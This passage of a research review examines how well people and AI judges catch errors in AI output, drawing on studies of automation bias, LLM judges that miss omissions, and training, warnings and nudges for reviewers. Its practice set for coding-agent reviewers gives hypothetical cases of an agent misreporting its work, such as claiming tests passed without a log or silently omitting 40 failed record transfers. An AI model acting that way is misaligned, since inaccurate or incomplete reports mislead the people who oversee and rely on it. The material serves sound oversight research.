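The researchers prepared notes that contained every fact on a list drawn from the transcript. They then removed one fact from a note in 293 test cases and added or altered something in 202. They measured how often each of eight versions of a judge scored the faulty note below its sound original, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rates ranged from 79% to 94% when content had been added or altered, but only from 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

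Working judges have no perfect original for comparison, so Fox and colleagues also measured how often they flagged a single note:

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once, yes or no, whether the transcript supports the note | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Ask the same, and whether anything important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Ask both questions eight times and average the scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
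| List the facts, check each one, and flag the note if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts within a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking whether anything important was missing mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note, complete or not. Fox and colleagues also tried scores instead of yes-or-no answers, repeated votes, different wording and a program that rewrote the prompt, but these did little better. One explicit instruction to report omissions nearly doubled detection, from 13.1% to 25.6%, without adding false alarms. But the judge given that instruction still flagged 12.1% of complete notes, above the 10% that the researchers considered usable. The program's most promising rewrite did 5.2 percentage points better than the original prompt on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points worse on new ones.

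Fox and colleagues connect the problem to AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark by Fu and colleagues that gives models an original document and an edited copy. Models were good at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Fu and colleagues suggested that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant parts of a text, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Performance recovered considerably when they marked each gap. Reviewers can't use this remedy because they would have to find a gap before they could mark it.

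Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped. In one method, the model that wrote the list never saw the note. A judge that had a list of facts but still gave one overall score ranked the incomplete note lower 63% of the time, up from 57% without the list. When it gave a separate verdict on each fact, the rate rose to 79%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering item by item rather than from having the list. People may not respond in the same way, but the result fits the contrast between COBPeer and the reminder emails.

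The experiment also supports letting one missing essential item decide the outcome. The judge checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact barely changed the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of incomplete notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. Extending the rule to less important facts raised detection to 59.0%, but it also raised false alarms to 35.7% of complete notes. The novices' results on harms show the same trade-off.

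The list method may have done well partly because Fox and colleagues used a similar listing process to build the test. They reply that a simpler method with different prompts ranked the notes about as well. A physician sided with their method on all ten notes where it disagreed with an ordinary judge. He did not know which judge had said what, but he was the study's lead author. The main experiments also limited how much most judges could reason. More reasoning closed about half the gap between an ordinary judge and the list method, so current models may do better than these figures suggest.

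### Using AI to look for gaps

Even the better method missed 63% of the incomplete notes, and its settings did not work well on notes by commercial scribes. It flagged 85.1% of the scribes' notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those an earlier audit had cleared. Some of those false alarms may have been real omissions, since the audit used strict criteria for what counted as one. With a new threshold, the method caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

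At those rates, an AI check that flags nothing is weak reassurance. If 15% of notes lack something important, so will about 11% of the notes that pass the check. A clinician who signs those notes unread because the software flagged nothing would often make an omission error.

AI systems also report gaps that don't exist. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists found 82% to 86% of the models' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst.

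The scientists commented 260 times on specific weaknesses of the AI reviews. In 37 of these comments, they complained that the AI had called something missing when the paper contained it. One model criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias in its pollution data, although the paper described the correction over several lines and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the length of the material. When the paper and its supporting files exceed what a model can hold, it works from its own summary and loses details. The 37 comments can't be used to calculate a rate of false claims, because the scientists chose when to comment. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

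The same study shows why AI help is still worth having. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the models' criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. The models also compared the authors' code with the paper, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes too long.

A reviewer of AI output could use a second AI system at two stages. After the reviewer has written a first list of expected evidence, the system can suggest more from the task description, without access to the report. It can then look for each item and quote the passage or file where it found it. The reviewer opens each quoted source, and searches for any item the system didn't find before sending a query. In the payment example, the system could compare the four changed files with the report in seconds, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether the longer wait matters.

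### What a list cannot catch

A list contains only what somebody thought of. If the reviewer in the example had never considered customers who buy two of the same item, the list would have omitted them. When a reviewer misses a gap, the team can add it to the standing list, but this helps only with later cases of the same kind.

Lists are also poor at catching invented content, because a false addition doesn't remove anything the reviewer expected to find. The list-based judge that flagged missing critical facts ranked notes with added or altered content below their originals only 66% of the time, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge. The note in which the AI scribe invented an aspirin allergy would pass the check "Does the note record allergies?" Reviewers therefore need to check in both directions, as auditors do, looking for what is missing from the output and for the support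 behind each important claim in it.

Evidence can be complete and still be bad. COBPeer checks whether authors described their methods, so a badly designed trial can pass if its authors describe the design fully. Likewise, the new test in the example passed but could not detect the fault. The reviewer discovered this only by running the test on the old code, which took some knowledge of software as well as a list.

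Finally, a fact may be present but in the wrong place. In 57 of the test cases, Fox and colleagues removed a fact from its proper place in the note but left another mention elsewhere, usually under a different heading. One of the two list-based methods flagged none of these notes, and the other flagged four. A doctor who checks only the allergy section before prescribing would miss an allergy that appears only in the patient's history, so the question on the list should be "Is the allergy in the allergy section?"

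## Practising on cases where the AI fails

A reviewer can know what evidence to expect and still not look for it, because the AI system is usually right. Practising on cases where the system fails is one possible remedy, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

### What the 2010 claim rested on

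The claim was based on two studies of people working with an automated aid. Skitka described one of them for NASA in *Automation* and published it as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). In that study, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a simplified flight simulator. The aid announced events and told the students how to respond. They could check its instructions against gauges and a map, which they knew were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

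Some students heard that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others heard that they must. A third group also heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. This group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they must. The explanation did not help students notice the unannounced events, of which students missed 1.85 on average. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect on either kind of error, and pairs did no better than individuals.

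The other study tested pilots in two-person crews, and they too showed automation bias.

The review's claim is correct if "prevented" means "eliminated", since even the best-informed students followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. But training did have some effect, because the explanation cut commission errors by about a third. Skitka compared different explanations and did not test exercises in catching the aid's mistakes. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review, later favoured such exercises. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) drew on experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology to suggest that training should take account of how much people learn from experiencing a failure.

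### Practice with missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system like the one in the sleep-deprivation experiment. The researchers excluded one student for not following the procedure. The system's automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault, and the researchers recorded which instrument readings each student opened.

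On the first day, the students learned to find and repair faults without the aid. On the second day, they practised with it on ten faults. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

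The test took place the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and practised on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm in time | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |
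| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The practised students did much better at the first missed alarm, but the others caught up by the second. The others seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the practised students did from two in training.

In the simulator, an unnoticed fault soon drove the oxygen or pressure out of range. Reviewers of AI output can't count on learning from such quick consequences. When a reviewer approves a report that omits a failed test, nothing may go wrong for weeks, and the reviewer may never hear about the mistake. Practice with feedback lets reviewers find out at once.

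The practice did not make students more careful about diagnoses. Before the first missed alarm in the test, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it. By then every student, including those who had only received a warning, had encountered two missed alarms in the test.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses

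In a companion experiment, also with 24 students, some students met wrong diagnoses during training instead of missed alarms. These students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But in an exploratory analysis described by Bahner and colleagues, they did not check the instruments more often while the aid reported no fault. Only about five of the 24 students followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, too few to estimate reliably how much the practice reduced such errors.

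*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger and more informative experiment, with 88 students who had first passed a test of finding faults without the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

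| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 students who had not encountered an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The difference is barely statistically significant. With one more error in the second group, it would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

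Among students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure also opened more of the readings they needed, 97.4% compared with 92.0% for the others. The extra checking took no measurable additional time.

The early failure also lowered students' trust in the aid, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students kept checking thoroughly even as their trust returned. A trainer who only asks reviewers how much they trust an AI system could therefore wrongly conclude that the benefit of practice had worn off.

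### How far the results apply

Bahner and colleagues conclude that practice helps only with the kind of failure practised, so training should cover every function of an aid and the ways each function can fail. If this holds for AI review, practice at noticing missing test logs may not help a reviewer reject a wrong recommendation.

The evidence for this is suggestive but comes from few students. In the missed-alarm experiment, the 80% was 8 of 10 students and the 18.2% was 2 of 11, and the comparison leaves out a few students. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true failure rate after practice could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 48%.

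The finding that practice did not carry over to diagnoses is weaker still, because it rests on finding no difference between two small groups. If practice with missed alarms had cut acceptance of the wrong diagnosis from 80% to 50%, an experiment of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time. The two experiments support each other, since each exercise improved only the check it required. But Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

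The participants were students new to the task, and they took the test within hours of practising. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that overreliance at work develops over months or years. The share of students who followed the first wrong diagnosis they saw ranged from about 20% to 74% across the Berlin experiments, so these percentages can't be used to predict what will happen in a particular workplace.

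The Berlin aid produced a short diagnosis that students could compare with a few readings, whereas a coding agent may write several pages and can fail in many more ways. An employer could test whether practice on one kind of failure helps reviewers catch another by randomly assigning new reviewers to practise on either missing logs or wrong recommendations, then testing everyone on both. This would take more people than the Berlin experiments had. If each reviewer were tested on one faulty case of each kind, and practice cut the error rate from 50% to 25%, each group would need about 58 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing each reviewer on several cases of each kind would reduce that number.

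Until there is better evidence on whether practising on one kind of failure helps reviewers notice other kinds, it makes sense to include every important kind in the practice. This may add a few unnecessary hours of training, but if the benefit doesn't carry over, reviewers who practised on only one kind would be unprepared for the others.

### Opening the evidence without taking it in

In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every relevant reading. That was only three or four people, but the same thing happened in later experiments.

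In the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 18 of them followed its first wrong diagnosis. Of those 18, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. The fault was not too hard to diagnose, since 13 of 14 students working without an aid got it right.

The students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, which suggests they never noticed the conflict.

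Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, 6 had not opened everything they needed. Another 4 had, but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these 4 said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this kind of inattention "looking-but-not-seeing", but the questions can't rule out that some of these students noticed the reading and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, but could not give a clear reason.

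A reviewer who opens a test log but doesn't notice that it belongs to an earlier version has the same problem, and telling them to open more files won't help.

A better exercise is to have reviewers write down what the evidence shows before they decide. For a test log, this could be the version, the number of tests and the number of failures. The reviewer then compares these with the agent's report. In some practice cases, the trainer can copy the Berlin method by hiding the material after the decision and asking the reviewer what it contained. A reviewer who opened the log but can't say which version it covered needs practice comparing logs with reports rather than a reminder to open them.

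### A practice set for reviewers of coding agents

The set below is an untested illustration based on these experiments. It is for people who approve coding agents' work, but the same kinds of failure occur in clinical notes and other documents.

| Failure | Practice case | How the reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing log | The agent reports that all tests passed but attaches no log | Look for the log before accepting the claim |
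| Unsupported claim | The agent states that a program now runs twice as fast, but measured only the new version | Look for a measurement of the old version |
| Wrong recommendation | The agent advises deleting a folder as unused, but a weekly billing program reads from it | Search for programs that use the folder |
| Silent gap | The agent moves 9,000 customer records to a new database and does not mention that 40 failed to transfer. No warning appears | Compare the number of records in the two databases |

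When the AI leaves out evidence without flagging it, nothing prompts the reviewer to check, as when an alarm fails to sound. A wrong recommendation is more like a wrong diagnosis, because the reviewer gets a definite answer and has to test it. A course should include several versions of each failure so that reviewers don't just memorise one example.

Some cases should require the reviewer to do something rather than just read. In the 2012 experiment with three versions of the aid, students checked simple diagnoses almost completely. To check diagnoses of the most complex faults, they also had to operate the system and watch the result, and students with the most automated aid often skipped this step. The new test in the payment example is a comparable case, because its flaw shows only when the reviewer runs it on the old code.

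The course could have two parts:

- The first part has 24 cases, with three of each failure and 12 sound ones. Reviewers work without time pressure and get feedback after every case.
- The second part has 60 cases at the normal working pace. Only four are faulty, one of each kind, and they appear at irregular intervals. Feedback comes after every 20 cases.

Failures are common in the first part so that reviewers meet each kind several times. The second part is closer to real work, where a reviewer may see many sound requests in a row. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. The Berlin students met two failures among ten practice faults, but the researchers did not compare different proportions.

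Feedback should do more than mark a decision right or wrong. After a case with a missing log, for example, the trainer can show the reviewer a complete version of the same report beside the faulty one. The practice software should also record which files the reviewer opened. If the reviewer never looked for the log, the trainer can check whether it was on their list of expected evidence. This helps the trainer decide whether the reviewer needs a better list or more practice using it.

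The Berlin results don't show how long the benefit lasts beyond a few hours. An employer could repeat the second part with new cases after a month, and use seeded cases in live work to see whether reviewers still catch each kind of failure.

### When practice teaches distrust

Half of the cases in the first part of the course are faulty, far more than in most review queues. Reviewers who expect the same rate at work might reject a lot of sound output. The trainer should tell them in advance that the practice set contains extra faults. The second part of the course gives them time to readjust.

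Excessive distrust hurts performance because a good aid usually improves it. In another experiment in Skitka's NASA report, students responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events with an aid and to 83.7 without one, even though the aid failed on 12 of them. A course that taught people to ignore the aid would have removed this benefit.

Distrust also doesn't guarantee careful checking. The students with the aid thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still relied on it as their cue to act, and missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

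Reichenbach and colleagues compared trust, checking and the acceptance of wrong diagnoses, but none of these measures would show whether a reviewer had begun to reject correct diagnoses. Trainers should therefore judge the course by reviewers' decisions on both faulty and sound cases, not by how sceptical reviewers say they are.

It helps to include sound cases that look suspicious at first. For example, an agent might report that it fixed a serious fault by changing one character, and attach a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A reviewer who rejects this report has learned to react to surprising claims instead of checking the evidence. If a reviewer's false-alarm rate rises during the course, the trainer can add more sound cases and ask the reviewer to name the evidence behind each rejection.

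## What AI literacy courses, warnings and on-screen cues achieve

Giving reviewers practice on an AI system's failures takes work, because somebody has to write the cases and go through the answers. A general course, a written warning or a coloured signal on the screen takes less. Researchers have tested all three, but in many of the studies it is unclear whether people judged better or merely became more suspicious.

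### Physicians who had taken an AI course

AI literacy is an understanding of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to use them sensibly. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation on each. Half of the physicians were offered sound recommendations for all six cases, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three.

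According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the scores average all six cases, the loss on the three with errors was probably more than 14 points, and perhaps twice that.

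Physicians who had taken the course still lost 14 points when given wrong advice. But everyone in the trial had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have lost more.

It is also unclear how far the wrong advice pulled physicians below what they could do alone. The comparison group received good advice, which may have improved its performance and widened the gap. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoided it by including a group without AI explanations in a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not raise it significantly, so the gap in that trial came mainly from the harm done by wrong explanations.

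In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague may do just as badly, in which case "automation bias" is a misleading name for the result. Researchers could settle this by giving physicians the same wrong recommendation and telling some it came from ChatGPT and others it came from a colleague. Worse performance in the ChatGPT group would point to automation bias, while equal performance would support the reply. If the source makes no difference, reviewers need practice in checking advice of any kind more than they need lessons about AI.

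To measure the effect of the course itself, researchers would instead have to randomly assign untrained physicians to take the course or wait for it, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong recommendations.

### Short courses with a comparison group

Two studies of school pupils did compare people with and without AI teaching, and they point in different directions.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year pupils in Estonia a short introduction to ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, also read how it works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely, which took about three and a half extra minutes. The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT answer they could accept or reject. Four of the answers were wrong.

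Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, while the others accepted 55.9%. With so few pupils, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The longer text had a clearer, harmful effect on how pupils judged right answers. Those who had read it rejected 36.8% of them, while the others rejected 19.1%. Calculated from these averages, d′ was about 0.4 with the longer text and 0.7 without it. The text seems to have made pupils readier to reject answers without helping them tell which ones were wrong.

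Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. Dropping careless readers from only one group would, if anything, make the text look more effective than it was. The pupils who read it also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so an employer can't judge a course by asking participants whether they learned something.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, got a better result with a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. In the practice part, small groups of pupils predicted whether a chatbot would answer a prompt well, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked information that the chatbot needed.

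| | Attended the workshop (76 pupils) | Did not attend (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The small difference on complete prompts could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the workshop made pupils suspicious of everything. This is encouraging for anyone teaching people to notice missing information. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop were absent on the day of the test. The pupils also mainly judged prompts, which are much shorter than the reports and notes reviewers handle at work.

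In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they noticed its influence but apparently did not recognize whether it had helped or harmed their accuracy. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion after such a case. All the students heard the lecture, so its effect is as uncertain as that of the physicians' course.

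### Correcting an AI's explanations

A course can also ask people to look for faults in the AI's reasoning. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) describes a test of this at Delft University of Technology, in which 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI system that was right 80% of the time advised them and highlighted the words that most influenced its answer.

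All participants judged ten reviews, did eight training tasks and then judged ten more reviews. Three quarters of them trained by "debugging", in which they corrected misleading highlights, said whether the AI's advice was right and then saw the correct solution. The advice was wrong in half of these tasks. The other participants judged eight ordinary reviews without feedback.

Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% after the debugging exercise. When participants started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards. So after debugging the AI, people used its good advice less and were no better at resisting its bad advice.

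He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI fail early put people off it. The decline was most visible among those who saw the wrong advice first, but the differences between groups, including the one that did no debugging, were not statistically significant. The sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so boredom or tiredness may explain some of the decline.

The participants also trusted the AI too little, whereas most reviewer training addresses too much trust. Before the exercise, they thought the AI was right about 58% of the time, when the true figure was 80%. An exercise in which half of the advice is wrong could hardly correct that belief. In the Berlin experiments on practice with failures, by contrast, most people had trusted the aid too much. Trainers should therefore find out whether reviewers trust the AI too much or too little before choosing a remedy.

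### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of dark and light cells and decided whether a patient was ill based on which colour was more common. An AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong about 10 of them, all with the same 60-to-40 split between the colours.

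The first experiment compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. The other two used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

| Experiment | What participants read | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of the recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% |
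| | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |

In Vicente and Matute's study, people who read about the 20% error rate did better than people who read nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the task. The researchers also conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the difference between 13% and 20% could easily be chance.

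The general warning reduced mistakes in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, which repeated it with new participants. Across the two experiments, people misjudged 24% of the pictures with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, 78 people who had no AI help misjudged only 4% of the same pictures. The pictures were therefore easy, and the AI's advice caused most of the mistakes, even among people who had just read that it could be wrong.

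The warnings did little or nothing to discourage people from following good advice. In every group with AI help, people went against about 1% to 2% of the correct recommendations. But anyone in this study could check a recommendation by looking at the picture. A warned reviewer who can't check a claim as easily may have to choose between accepting it and rejecting it on suspicion, as the Estonian pupils perhaps did.

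The participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy help explain why the warnings had a weak effect. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates, yet they followed wrong advice more often than any other group. Most people could work out that the AI made mistakes, but they needed to know where it made them. A warning about the kind of picture it got wrong might have helped more.

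Some people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI misjudged 15% of pictures of the same kind if they had read the warning and 24% if they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who had never had the AI's help misjudged 6%.

### Effort, bonuses and attitudes

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a job closer to a reviewer's. They showed 2,784 people tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors. Participants had to accept each figure or mark it as wrong.

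The experiment randomly varied three things. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, some people had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and some could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the same seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

Neither the bonus nor the early errors made a clear difference. But participants who did not recognise the early errors would have had no reason to become more careful. In the Berlin experiments, feedback or a clear failure gave people that reason.

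In *Bias in the Loop*, people accepted more of the wrong figures when they had to type the correct value for any figure they rejected. Beck and colleagues stress this result in the published version, but the requirement also made people reject fewer of the right figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a fuller analysis found no difference. The extra effort mainly made people more willing to accept figures, whether right or wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person mark errors and another correct them, so that rejecting a figure takes the reviewer no more effort than accepting it.

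A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical accepted fewer wrong figures, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so a habit of rejecting improved accuracy here. It might not do so where faults are rare, so employers should not take this result as a reason to hire sceptics.

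People's knowledge mattered more than any of the experimental changes. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that didn't fit the definitions in the instructions. Only 21% of people accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two methods of counting emissions from electricity, and a warning to be careful can't teach those methods.

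### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are features of a task that slow people down before they accept an AI's answer. The best-known kind makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, summarises evidence that forcing functions have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

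Forcing functions do not work everywhere. Three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The Delft participants all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, then ignored much of its good advice. That study had no comparison group that skipped the first step, so it doesn't show whether committing made people more likely to ignore the advice.

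A newer test concerns the plans that many AI systems now present before starting work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

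Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both kinds of question brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful than the one about assumptions. Earlier research had also found that people often disliked the forcing functions that worked best, so user preference is a poor basis for choosing one.

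The question about assumptions may have worked because it directs attention to something the plan leaves unstated. A list of expected evidence does much the same, and reviewers can commit to it in advance even when they can't do the whole task themselves first.

### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a second trial, which tested a nudge, a change to the screen that steers people without restricting their choices. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw two cues alongside the recommendations.

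One cue was an accuracy anchor, which stated how often ChatGPT had been right on standard medical tests. The other was a traffic light with a percentage for each recommendation. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, explains how the light worked. Three AI models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
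- Orange meant that it was above that level but short of 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and a standard safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). If wrong advice did as much harm here as in the first trial, the cues recovered about half of the loss, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The trial tested the two cues only in combination, but the traffic light may have contributed more than the anchor, since telling people that an AI was 80% correct had no clear effect in Vicente and Matute's first experiment.

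A green or orange light on a faulty recommendation can lead to a commission error, and a red light on a sound one can lead to a false alarm. The planned analyses included a comparison of the nudge's effect across colours, but the 7.6 points are an average over all of them and don't show how physicians responded to a misleading light.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 80 of those and for 90 of the 900 correct ones. A physician who checks only the red cases would check 170 recommendations and accept 20 wrong ones without checking them. That may be a good use of limited time, but only if the light is as accurate as the physician believes.

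The light may also be less accurate in practice than in the trial. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, but in ordinary use the errors would be ChatGPT's own. The rating models may catch fewer of those, because one of the three was the same model that wrote the recommendations, and the other two may miss some of the same errors. To learn what happens when the light is wrong, researchers could show green beside some wrong recommendations and red beside some right ones, then count how many of each the physicians accept.

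### The interventions compared

"Unknown" marks cells for which there is no study. Unless otherwise noted, the first figure is for people who had the intervention and the second is for people who did not.

| What researchers tested | On whom | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-hour AI literacy course | 44 physicians (Qazi's 2025 trial) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lecture followed by a case with AI | 185 medical students (Hayden and colleagues) | Unknown | Unknown |
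| Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 36 pupils (Puppart and Aru) | 49% v 56%, not significant | 37% v 19% |
| Two-hour workshop with practice | 116 pupils (Clerc and colleagues) | Incomplete prompts: 52% v 67% | Complete prompts: 26% v 21%, not significant |
| Debugging the AI's explanations | 234 people online (He and colleagues) | 39% after, 36% before | 70% after, 62% before |
| Statement that 20% of advice is wrong | 175 students (Vicente and Matute) | 13% v 29% | 1% to 2% in each group |
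| General warning | 198 and 243 people online (Vicente and Matute) | 17% v 30%, then 32% v 35% (not significant) | 1% to 2% in each group |
| Bonus for accuracy | 2,784 people online (Beck and colleagues) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Having to type the correct value | The same 2,784 people | Rose | Fell |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | 214 people (Ghosh and colleagues) | Fell | Unknown |
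| Three forcing functions in judging the risk of violence | 373 people (*AI Watchdog*) | No reduction | Unknown |
| Accuracy anchor and traffic light | 72 physicians (Qazi's 2026 trial) | Unknown; overall score rose 7.6 points | Unknown |

The figures for debugging cover only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, so they look high compared with the others. The tasks also varied so much in difficulty that percentages in different rows can't be used to rank the interventions.

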